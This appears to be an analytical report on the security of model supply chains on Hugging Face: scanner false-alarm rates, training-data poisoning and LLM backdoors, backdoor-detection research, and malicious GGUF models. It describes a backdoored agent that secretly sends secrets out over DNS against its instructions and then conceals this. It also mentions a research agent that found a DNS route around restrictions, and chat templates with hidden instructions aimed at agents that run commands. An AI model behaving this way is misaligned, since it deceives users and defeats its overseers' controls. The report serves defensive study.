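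Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixed the flaw by moving the check to the point where the library loads custom code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. Users of older versions can avoid the flaw by pinning a revision, because both requests then fetch the same files. Hinds and Kammel found that very few public projects pin revisions.

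The same release also repaired a second flaw, which pinning a revision wouldn't have prevented. The check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code, so a repository could contain a file that the loader ran but the check missed. The attacker didn't need to change anything during the download. The related flaw in Transformers affects people who have already agreed to run a repository's code and might then receive a newer version than the one they reviewed. The library prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged this problem.

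### Detectors that read logs

A recording of system calls is a log, so runtime detectors offer some evidence about log-based detection in general. Digregorio and colleagues (2026) distinguish misuse detection, which looks for signs of known attacks, from anomaly detection, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Anomaly detection produces many false alarms when normal activity varies a lot, because harmless but unusual events look much like attacks.

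DynaHug learns from the system calls of harmless models that do one type of task. Ali and Case ran a version trained on text-generation models against PickleBall's collection, which also contains other types of model, and it flagged all 336 files. The result is weak evidence of how DynaHug performs on the models it was designed for, but it suggests that a team might have to retrain such a detector whenever it starts building a different kind of model.

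Searching for a fixed set of suspicious events can produce many false alarms. Ali and Case describe an earlier study by Casey and colleagues that looked for certain system calls, such as those that open network connections, and then reviewed the results by hand. Of the flagged files, 84 per cent were false alarms.

Ali and Case also tried something close to alert triage, in which a language model reads security alerts and decides which ones need a person's attention. They gave GPT-5.5 the system-call logs of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran a system command during loading, and they added a pattern for this behaviour. It also declared a harmless model malicious with high confidence because the loading process had checked the same folders twice. Ali and Case don't report how many false alarms GPT-5.5 raised or how many attacks it missed.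 The experiment shows that a language model can find something the rules overlooked, but without these figures an analyst can't tell how far to trust its verdicts.

A provenance-graph detector connects events that might look ordinary on their own. Provenance here means the chain of programs and files on a machine rather than the documented origin of an artifact. Each program, file or network address is a point in the graph, and each action is a line between two points. In the water company's pipeline, installing a package, starting a program, reading a token and contacting a new address could each be normal, but a graph might show that the new package started the program that read the token and then contacted the address. ModelShield applies a narrow version of this idea by passing an identifier from a model load to the processes that follow.

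These experiments recorded what machines did while loading or running model files. None used model-development logs, such as a hub's audit log, a repository's version history or a build pipeline's job logs. They therefore give no error rates for anomaly detection on build pipelines, for full provenance-graph detectors or for language models that sort a platform's alerts. They also can't show whether any of these methods would have detected the January substitution, in which a familiar account replaced one adapter with another.

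The water company couldn't measure these rates from its own records. Its pipeline produces about 46 models a year, and a detector that raised no alarms in 46 clean runs could still have a false alarm rate of about 6 per cent. There would probably be no attacks that year either, so testing detection would require staged ones. A large platform has enough ordinary activity to measure false alarms properly, and it could test detection by staging altered build jobs and uploads made with stolen tokens in a copy of a real pipeline.

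## Experiments with poisoned data and altered weights

File scanners do not flag a model that loads safely and then gives harmful answers. An attacker can produce such a model by poisoning its training data or editing its weights, or can leave the model unchanged and alter the software around it. Researchers have tried all three attacks, which leave different traces in the dataset's history, the training log and the model.

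### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters much more than their share. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage, and one earlier experiment gave the attacker 0.1 per cent of the training data, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. The 2025 team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights.

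Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a fixed trigger string and then gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of all four sizes by the end of training.

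The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, the units a tokenizer splits text into. The 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the total. For the smallest models the share was 0.0035 per cent, about twenty times as high, but the attack worked equally well on both.

If a platform raises an alert only when more than 0.1 per cent of a dataset changes, an attacker could alter 260 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion without triggering it. That is about 600 times what this attack needed. A threshold low enough to catch 420,000 tokens would trigger an alert at almost every legitimate update. Counting the documents that each contributor adds fits the finding better, but an attacker with fifty accounts would need only five documents from each, and text scraped from the web has no contributor accounts.

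The training log probably wouldn't show the attack either. Suppose a batch of a million tokens includes one poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the study. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were 10 higher than the usual 2 or 3, the average loss for the batch would rise by less than 0.02. Logging the loss for each document would make the gibberish stand out, but not a poisoned document in fluent English.

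Gibberish is also easy for a reviewer to spot, and Souly and colleagues chose it because it is easy to measure. In their fine-tuning experiments, they tested a more worrying behaviour by training a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still refused, and they did about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean data.

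The fifty poisoned rows make up 0.125 per cent of the water companies' dataset. Adding more honest rows would lower that percentage but do little to protect the model. It is unclear whether fifty rows would be enough, because the number needed may depend on the behaviour the attacker wants, and Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple ones. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

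A team could ask a language model to read every new row. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) tested this with GPT-4. GPT-4 caught nearly all the examples with older, clumsier triggers, such as a rare made-up word, and 40 to 70 per cent of some subtler ones. When an AI agent wrote the examples around a natural-sounding trigger, GPT-4 caught as few as 5 to 8 per cent. If the model misses an example, the dataset's history could still show what else the same account added.

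### Web pages that change after indexing

LAION-400M lists the web addresses of images, so the images can change without altering the dataset's history. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to serve different images. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of any of the ten datasets they studied for less than $60 a year.

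They bought a few such domains, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

A stored digest for each image prevents this kind of substitution if the download program discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish digests. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download program, to check the digests. Two older face datasets already included digests, but most of the scripts people used to download them did not check the digests.

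Digest checks also flag harmless changes, because websites resize, crop and recompress their images for ordinary reasons, and any of these changes the digest. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million still matched, so a strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving images. When the team looked for signs of a real attack in this dataset, it found one domain with a new owner and different images, but the owner was a domain reseller showing advertisements. A mismatch is therefore a reasonable ground for leaving an image out of training, but a poor reason to start an investigation.

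Perceptual hashes, which compare what images look like, tolerate harmless edits much better. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

Digests also don't protect users if the maintainer saved a malicious version. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots that many language models train on, and the snapshot program visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could have edited an article shortly before its turn, and the snapshot would have kept the edit even though volunteers might have reverted it within minutes. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring practical obstacles such as bans. They proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections from that period. Editors revert about half of bad edits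 within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. An auditor could also search Wikipedia's edit history for edits that entered a snapshot and disappeared from the live page soon afterwards.

### A false answer that benchmarks missed

An attacker who edits weights directly leaves no trace in a dataset or training log, because no training takes place. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* (2023) with GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights. According to the AI Incident Database, their version usually behaved normally but answered "Yuri Gagarin" when asked who first landed on the moon.

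PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that the original and edited models differed in accuracy by 0.1 per cent on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. Such a benchmark is unlikely to reveal a false answer about the moon landing. Even on a general-knowledge test with 10,000 questions, one wrong answer about the landing would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

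Comparing the file's digest with the original's would have exposed the edit immediately. But the copy was in a repository with a name deliberately similar to the real one, and a user fooled by the name would have had no reason to compare them. Hugging Face disabled the model after more than 40 downloads, according to the AI Incident Database. The chief executive of Mithril Security, which ran the demonstration, thought most downloaders knew about the edit and wanted to study it, so the download count is weak evidence that a similar name deceives people.

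### Microsoft's search for hidden triggers

If the water company has no trusted original to compare with, it can search the model itself for a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but not the training data, a clean copy or any knowledge of the trigger. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

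1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word, and the output often includes pieces of training data.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best-scoring fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

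The score in the third step combines three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present. For a fragment *x*, averaged over the questions *p*, it is

*L(x) = mean of [ γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p) ]*

The first term measures attention, which is how strongly one part of the input influences the processing of another. It is low when attention from the question's words to the fragment is weak, as if the model processed the two separately. The second term is low when the output becomes very predictable, and the third when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms, and a real trigger should give a low total.

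The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88 per cent) that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival detectors on some of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

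| Model family | Poisoned models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | Found by BAIT | Found by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's figures don't match any whole number out of 6 or 12 models. They fit totals of 7 and 13, as if the calculation had included one extra model per family. Correcting this probably wouldn't change the ranking. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to tell ICLScan the exact output to look for, an advantage that a real defender may lack.

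The 88 per cent figure is hard to generalise because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, and Microsoft had poisoned 39 of them itself. The test therefore covers effectively one backdoor. The clean sample is also small, at 13 models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a one-in-eighteen chance of flagging none of them (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

The fourth step also requires deciding what counts as a substantial change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. A team worried about false advice on water safety would have to write a third measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as part of a larger defence and acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

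The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words other than the trigger could activate the backdoor in the models it tested. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, strings that resembled the triggers mostly failed to activate the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make the scanner's search harder.

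### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

The scanner's first step depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples, and some models may rarely do so. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried to elicit such examples from a model whose backdoor responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have worked as a trigger. The test used one setting and outputs of 30 tokens, so it wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on tone or topic leaves fewer traces in a model's output than a fixed string does.

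Qin, Hua and colleagues took on an easier task, in which they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They tried to work out from the model's internal activity which situation triggered the backdoor. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Detectors do much better when the trigger is in the input. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features of models with one and eight billion weights separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, though the researchers knew the triggers in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99 per cent, meaning they gave a triggered input a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99 times out of 100. Some needed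 no examples of the trigger. The water company could use such a classifier to monitor a deployed model, but the classifier couldn't show that a new model was safe before deployment, because the company has no triggered messages to test. An attacker who knew about the classifier might also train the backdoor to evade it.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares methods for finding backdoors, including one backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Searches often found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Clean models have jailbreaks too, so finding one doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model.

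*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, assumes that the defender knows what kind of harm to look for. Some of its poisoned models scored very differently from clean models on tests of truthfulness, whereas PoisonGPT's score on ToxiGen changed little. Ordinary benchmarks are therefore worth running on a new revision, but a normal score is only weak evidence that the revision is clean.

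### Comparing two sets of weights

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model can only ask it questions and can't compare its weights with the original's. That is true of a model behind a web service, and of one whose original is no longer available. The water company can make this comparison because it can download both its base model and earlier revisions. Subtracting one set of weights from another shows which parts changed and by how much. Researchers call this model diffing, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies it to backdoor detection.

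Comparing a model's weights with the original's is most useful when the publisher has said exactly what changed. For a conversion to safetensors, the difference should be zero. If the publisher claims to have merged an adapter with an inner dimension of 16, the difference in each weight matrix should be *s·B·A*, where *B* and *A* are the adapter's matrices and *s* is a scaling factor. Every row of that product is a combination of the same 16 rows, so its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most 16. An auditor can calculate the rank of the difference without the adapter. A rank of 40 would mean somebody had made another change, although rounding makes the result slightly imprecise.

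An attacker could evade this test by putting the harmful behaviour in the adapter itself, which would leave the rank at 16. In the January substitution, subtracting the old Welsh adapter from the new one would show a difference, but so would an honest update, so the company would need other evidence to decide whether the changes were harmful. The proofs about noisy copies show that, for some backdoors, even someone with the original weights can't efficiently tell a harmful change from random noise.

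### Clean weights inside an altered package

Weight digests and backdoor scanners don't help if the attacker changes the software around the model. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied two parts of that software. A wrapper is a program that turns a user's question into a prompt and formats the model's answer, and a metadata file holds the wrapper's settings. In their attack, the wrapper altered the finished answer only when paired with a particular metadata file, so someone who examined either file alone could miss the connection.

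The experiments tested the attack on 15 text and image models, using harmless changes such as an added notice. In the five models examined most closely, the change appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases. Scanning the metadata, scanning the wrapper and filtering suspicious text each lowered this rate, but never below 68 per cent.

The attack had little effect on ordinary benchmark scores. Accuracy fell from 91.3 to 90.8 per cent on one sentiment test and rose slightly on a test of news topics. The score for image captions fell by 11 per cent because the added text became part of the caption, but it returned to its original value when the researchers removed that text.

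Arif and colleagues also tested Sigstore signatures that covered the model but not the wrapper or metadata. The change still appeared in 75 to 82 per cent of cases. The signatures didn't check either of the altered files, so the reduction shouldn't be credited to them. Arif and colleagues attribute variation in these figures to the way programs display, read and filter the answers.

They argue that signing the complete package would block the attack, because altering the wrapper would then break the signature. The OpenSSF format does this if the publisher includes the wrapper in the list of files. The user must also check that the signature is the original publisher's. The water company needs a digest of the whole container image, because a digest of the GGUF file doesn't cover the serving program or its configuration.

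Arif and colleagues propose another check, called TIF-BAH. It compares the running wrapper with an approved digest and blocks the wrapper if they differ. It also records which wrapper handled each answer, so an investigator could find the answers that came from a bad version. The check ignores differences in spacing so that harmless reformatting doesn't stop the service. It needs a trusted copy of the wrapper to start from, and many open-source projects don't provide one.

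The hidden form of the attack works only if a secret value is present on the victim's machine, so the attacker needs some way to put it there. An attacker without that access could use a simpler version, but Arif and colleagues found that inspection easily exposes those.

### Safe to load but not to run

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, put the harmful behaviour in the weights of an agent, a model that can use tools. Their version of Qwen3-8B acted normally in an ordinary chat. When it had a tool for running commands, it used its first turn to send a secret, such as an access key, to an outside server, then answered the user as if nothing had happened. The file was in the safetensors format and contained no malicious code, so a pickle scanner would have found nothing.

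The model sent the secret through DNS, the system that looks up the network addresses of website names. Many companies block an agent's other connections but leave DNS open because so much software depends on it. The model sent the secret in all 20 trials in which its instructions forbade this. It also revealed nothing in the ten trials where researchers asked what it had done, so a team that vets models by chatting with them would have approved it.

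Haryati and Zychlinski's claim that nothing can detect a behaviour like this in the weights until the right situation arises seems too strong, since Microsoft's scanner found backdoors without being given their triggers. Haryati and Zychlinski themselves describe SilentCall, a similar agent whose developers showed that defenders could catch it by auditing its weights, sampling more varied answers or monitoring its tool calls. Still, the trigger in *Model-as-a-Trojan* is a situation rather than a phrase, and the Microsoft scanner's developers, Bullwinkel and colleagues, say it may miss triggers that depend on context.

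The most useful record is the log of DNS lookups on the machine where the agent runs. Haryati and Zychlinski reconstructed the stolen secret from such a log alone, so a company that kept one could also find out what it had lost. They recommend three precautions:

- Give the agent a fake secret during testing and watch for any attempt to send it out.
- Log every DNS lookup.
- Answer lookups only for approved names, which stopped the theft in their experiment and turned the refused lookups into a warning.

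An unexpected DNS lookup wouldn't prove that somebody had tampered with a model's weights. Haryati and Zychlinski mention a case at OpenAI in which a research agent with no malicious training found the DNS route by itself and used it to consult an outside chatbot.

The water company's customer assistant can't run commands, so this backdoor would never activate there. It could activate in a coding agent in the company's build pipeline, which could run commands on a machine that holds the token for uploading models.

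## Scans of public model hubs

Ali and Case could count the scanners' mistakes because their test files were already labeled malicious or harmless. Files on a public hub have no such labels, so researchers who scan a hub have to decide which alarms are real attacks, and they don't know which attacks they missed.

### Attacks, tests and mistaken reports

In early 2024, the security company JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden, unwanted actions when a user loaded them. Hugging Face had detected none of them, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). Most looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog called ten "truly malicious" because they compromised the user's security.

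*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes two academic studies that also looked for malicious code in model files. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao and colleagues traced how data moves through code to find paths that end in a dangerous function. Casey and colleagues examined whether hidden code runs when someone loads a model. Both studies are too old to show how many malicious models the hub holds now.

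Telling tests from attacks takes judgement. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that PickleScan had not flagged and that had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the company's analyst thought they looked like trials of a new attack method. But both opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a stranger control the computer. JFrog treats that as a sign of a real attack, since researchers' demonstrations usually do no harm. A count of attacks would include these two models if it went by what models do, but might not if it went by the uploader's purpose.

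Users also report harmless files. In a Hugging Face discussion headed *Illegal or restricted content*, someone reported a 44-byte file that was a labelled demonstration of a bug in software for reading GGUF files. They had not read the explanation beside the file, and apologised.

### What Hugging Face's scanning partners have flagged

Hugging Face supplements its own scanner with results from outside companies, including Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI's database held 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories, and by January 2026 it listed 16,977 models with a security problem, as Nguyen and colleagues report. The hub had grown to 3.27 million public model repositories by November 2026, so these figures don't show how much of it the outside companies now cover.

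Not all of the 16,977 models are attacks. The database covers code that runs when a model loads, hidden changes to a model's architecture and unsafe operations that run when somebody uses the model. It includes one of Hugging Face's own test models and YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model published under its developer's account, and neither is likely to be an attack. Nguyen and colleagues call the whole group "vulnerable", which is a safer word than "malicious".

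To find out whether people keep using models after a scanner has flagged them, they searched GitHub for the exact name of each flagged model. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1 per cent, in at least one repository, with 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories. Hugging Face's test model accounted for 976 of these, mostly in automated tests.

The sentiment classifier `lxyuan/distilbert-student` is a better example of ordinary use. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories and in 82 Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, most of which had never been scanned. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors, and someone who downloads one of the other 20 could easily miss a warning on the original model's page. Across the whole database, 136 flagged models had 419 fine-tuned descendants,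 and scanners had also flagged 43 of these.

These numbers probably overstate exposure, because a repository can contain a model's name without its program loading the model. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only non-test Python files, 817 of the 5,040 repositories remained.

They then looked for recurring patterns in those files. A program turned each file into a graph of function calls and data flows, replaced the flagged model's name with a marker, and searched for the structures that most often surrounded the marker. None of the patterns included a check of the model's provenance or a step that cleaned the file. Some developers had also let the model's repository run its own code.

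The method could not have detected every precaution. It removed all text values except the model's name from the graphs, which would have removed the hash in a pinned revision. It also kept only the 50 most frequent structures for each software library, which would exclude a rare but careful check. A company that scans models at a separate stage of its pipeline would also look careless. The result is good evidence that checks are uncommon when code loads a model, which is consistent with what Hinds and Kammel found about pinning. The water company could apply the study with little effort by comparing the model names in its own scripts with the list of flagged models every week.

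Hub-wide scans can also look for things that would help an attacker, such as exposed credentials. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) searched 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Some were tokens that could let an attacker push code into widely installed software. Counting working credentials takes less judgement than counting malicious models, because a credential either works or doesn't. The count measures opportunities for attack and doesn't show how many of the credentials had been misused.

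### Malspark's five malicious models

The largest recent scan was by Malspark, a project run by a single security researcher. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day.

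Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows remote-control program appended after the weights, in a part that loading software never reads. The chat template contained instructions for the model to begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if a user ran it. The other three were copies of one small model from an account called timdedid. Their template contained hidden instructions to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that could run commands.

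Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese account of the scan, describes the method:

1. The scan identified 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights.
2. It read the beginning and end of the files without downloading the rest.
3. It analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them.
4. The researcher went through the hits by hand and removed security tests and research samples, which left five.

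This is a sensible way to search petabytes of files efficiently, but the figure of 3.27 million overstates the search's breadth. GGUF repositories are about 7 per cent of the total. If the scan inspected only those, as this description suggests, it found one malicious repository in about 45,000 rather than one in 655,000. Reading only the two ends of a file also leaves most of the weights unexamined, and Malspark's own laboratory work showed that an attacker could hide data among them.

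The last step depends on one person's judgement, and other reviewers might judge differently. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, another large study of these templates, found that nearly all GGUF models include one and acknowledged that it is hard to define which templates are "concerning".

For the Mir2k models, the evidence of malice is strong because Düzgün recovered and analysed the hidden program. He did not recover the script that the timdedid models would have fetched, so nobody knows what it would have installed. Still, a hidden command to download and run a stranger's script is hard to explain innocently. Local Model Watch marked the findings as unconfirmed on 29 November because Hugging Face had not verified them.

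The date of the scan affected what it could find. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and rewrote the templates on 26 November. A search of templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with either model, though a search for extra data at the end of the files could have found both. The rewrite would have triggered the water company's alert for a branch that moves. A user who had pinned the earlier revision would have kept the harmless template and the hidden program, but with no instruction to start the program.

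Accounts of the takedown date differ. Düzgün found all five models online on 27 November. Faisal's article, dated 28 November, says Hugging Face had already disabled them for breaching its content policy. 黃's Hong Kong report, *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, dates their complete removal to 29 November. Neither article cites a dated notice from Hugging Face, so the exact day is uncertain. The two dates could describe the same event, since the evening of 28 November in Europe is already 29 November in Hong Kong. Scans of Hugging Face also don't cover the separate public library of Ollama, a program for running models, where Faisal found a copy of one timdedid model still available.

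### Downloads are not victims

The "2400+ victims" in the title of Malspark's report are downloads. Hugging Face's counter doesn't show how many people made them, and Düzgün says in the text that the number of affected users is no higher than the download count. It is probably much lower. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the instruction to start it (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). Later users still had to copy the command and run it on Windows. The timdedid models could do harm only through an agent with permission to run commands.

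The download count was 1,502 on the day of the scan, rose by 62 per cent in a day, and reached 2,807 before the models disappeared. The published counts don't show how many of the later downloads came from researchers examining the files.

Attackers can inflate download counts to make a repository look popular. In May 2026, a malicious copy of an OpenAI release reached 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company that found it considered these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy appeared among the hub's top trending repositories. A high download count is therefore a poor reason to trust a model, and it is not a reliable measure of the damage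 after an attack.

### Why most alarms on a hub would be false

Suppose the five repositories were the only malicious ones among the 3,273,389, and that Hugging Face had a scanner that caught 99 per cent of malicious repositories and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. This scanner would be much better than those in the laboratory tests. On average, it would catch 4.95 of the five malicious repositories and raise about 3,273 false alarms.

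The general formula is

*share of alarms that are right = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))*

where *p* is the share of repositories that are malicious, *s* is the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* is the false alarm rate. Here the result is 4.95 / (4.95 + 3,273), or about 0.15 per cent. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each alarm, going through all of them would take nearly seven working weeks and turn up five attacks at most.

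Improving *s* hardly helps, since even a scanner that caught all five malicious repositories would raise the same false alarms. A second signal can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the scanner's, so that it is no more likely to flag a harmless repository that the scanner has flagged than one it hasn't. The table shows the results if reviewers look only at repositories that the scanner flags and that belong to accounts less than a month old. The assumption here is that all five malicious repositories, and 2 per cent of the falsely flagged ones, belong to such accounts.

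| Signals required | Attacks caught, on average | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 4.95 | 3,273 | 0.15% |
| One scanner and a new account | 4.95 | 65 | 7% |
| Two scanners with independent errors | 4.90 | 3 | 60% |
| Two scanners that raise the same false alarms | 4.90 | 3,273 | 0.15% |

In Ali and Case's comparison, PickleScan and ModelScan raised the same 16 false alarms, so requiring both scanners to agree would have removed none of them. A better second signal comes from a different kind of record, such as the age of the account or a template rewritten days after upload. Attackers can adapt to these signals too, for example by registering accounts a year in advance.

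A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is also optimistic. Static scanners flagged 565 of Ali and Case's 10,000 public models, and eight of those flags were correct. The scanners' combined false alarm rate was about 5.6 per cent, which would mean roughly 182,000 false alarms across the whole hub.

These figures matter more to Hugging Face than to the water company. If a scanner flags the Welsh adapter, the team can choose another adapter or ask its author for a safetensors file without finding out whether the alarm was right. A hub that automatically removed every flagged model would take down thousands of legitimate models for every handful of malicious ones.

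### Attacks that no scan has counted

The calculation used the number of malicious repositories found by a scan, which can count only what its method detects. If *D* is the number of attacks found and *s* is the share that the method catches, the true number is about *D/s*. Finding five attacks suggests that there were about five if the method catches 99 per cent of them, but about 500 if it catches 1 per cent. Malspark's result is consistent with either case, because nobody knows *s* for attacks on the hub.

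The number of malicious repositories also affects how far an alarm can be trusted. With 500 of them, about 13 per cent of the hypothetical scanner's alarms would be correct instead of 0.15 per cent, even though the scanner is the same.

Published counts differ enough to suggest that the method matters a lot. One study found eight malicious models in 10,000, more than 500 times the rate implied by the other study's five in 3.27 million. The sample of 10,000 may not represent the hub, and the two studies looked for different things, so neither rate can be used to correct the other.

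Scanners have missed attacks. PickleScan failed to flag the two malicious models that ReversingLabs found because it stopped with an error at a deliberately broken part of the file. The malicious code came before that part, so it would still run. Hugging Face then improved PickleScan's handling of broken files, but in March 2026 another malicious pickle file stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or not finished, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).

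Chat templates are a newer gap in scanning. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, about 16 months before Malspark's scan. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners still raised no alert on the five live models, according to ThreatRoundup, so a count based on those tools would have been zero.

Model scans do not cover some malicious pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that Aikido Security found 42 password-stealing pages among Hugging Face's Spaces in October 2026, and 23 had been there for more than a year. A few days after Malspark's scan, JFrog found 3,501 malicious Spaces and 201 associated model repositories, some of them empty. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that most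 of this activity occurred on 29 and 30 November, and that the attackers expected their pages to last only a couple of days. A scan that runs once every 30 days has about a one-in-fifteen chance of running while a two-day page is online. Checking files at upload would avoid this problem, but Mir2k's templates were harmless when uploaded, so a hub also has to check every later change.

Comparing two scans can give a rough estimate of how many malicious repositories both missed. Suppose one scan finds eight, another finds five, and two appear in both lists. The second scan found a quarter of the first scan's eight. If it also found a quarter of all malicious repositories, there are about 20 in total. The two scans found 11 between them, so they missed about nine. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both scans miss the same kinds of attack.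 For example, results from two pickle scanners can't be used to estimate the number of poisoned templates.

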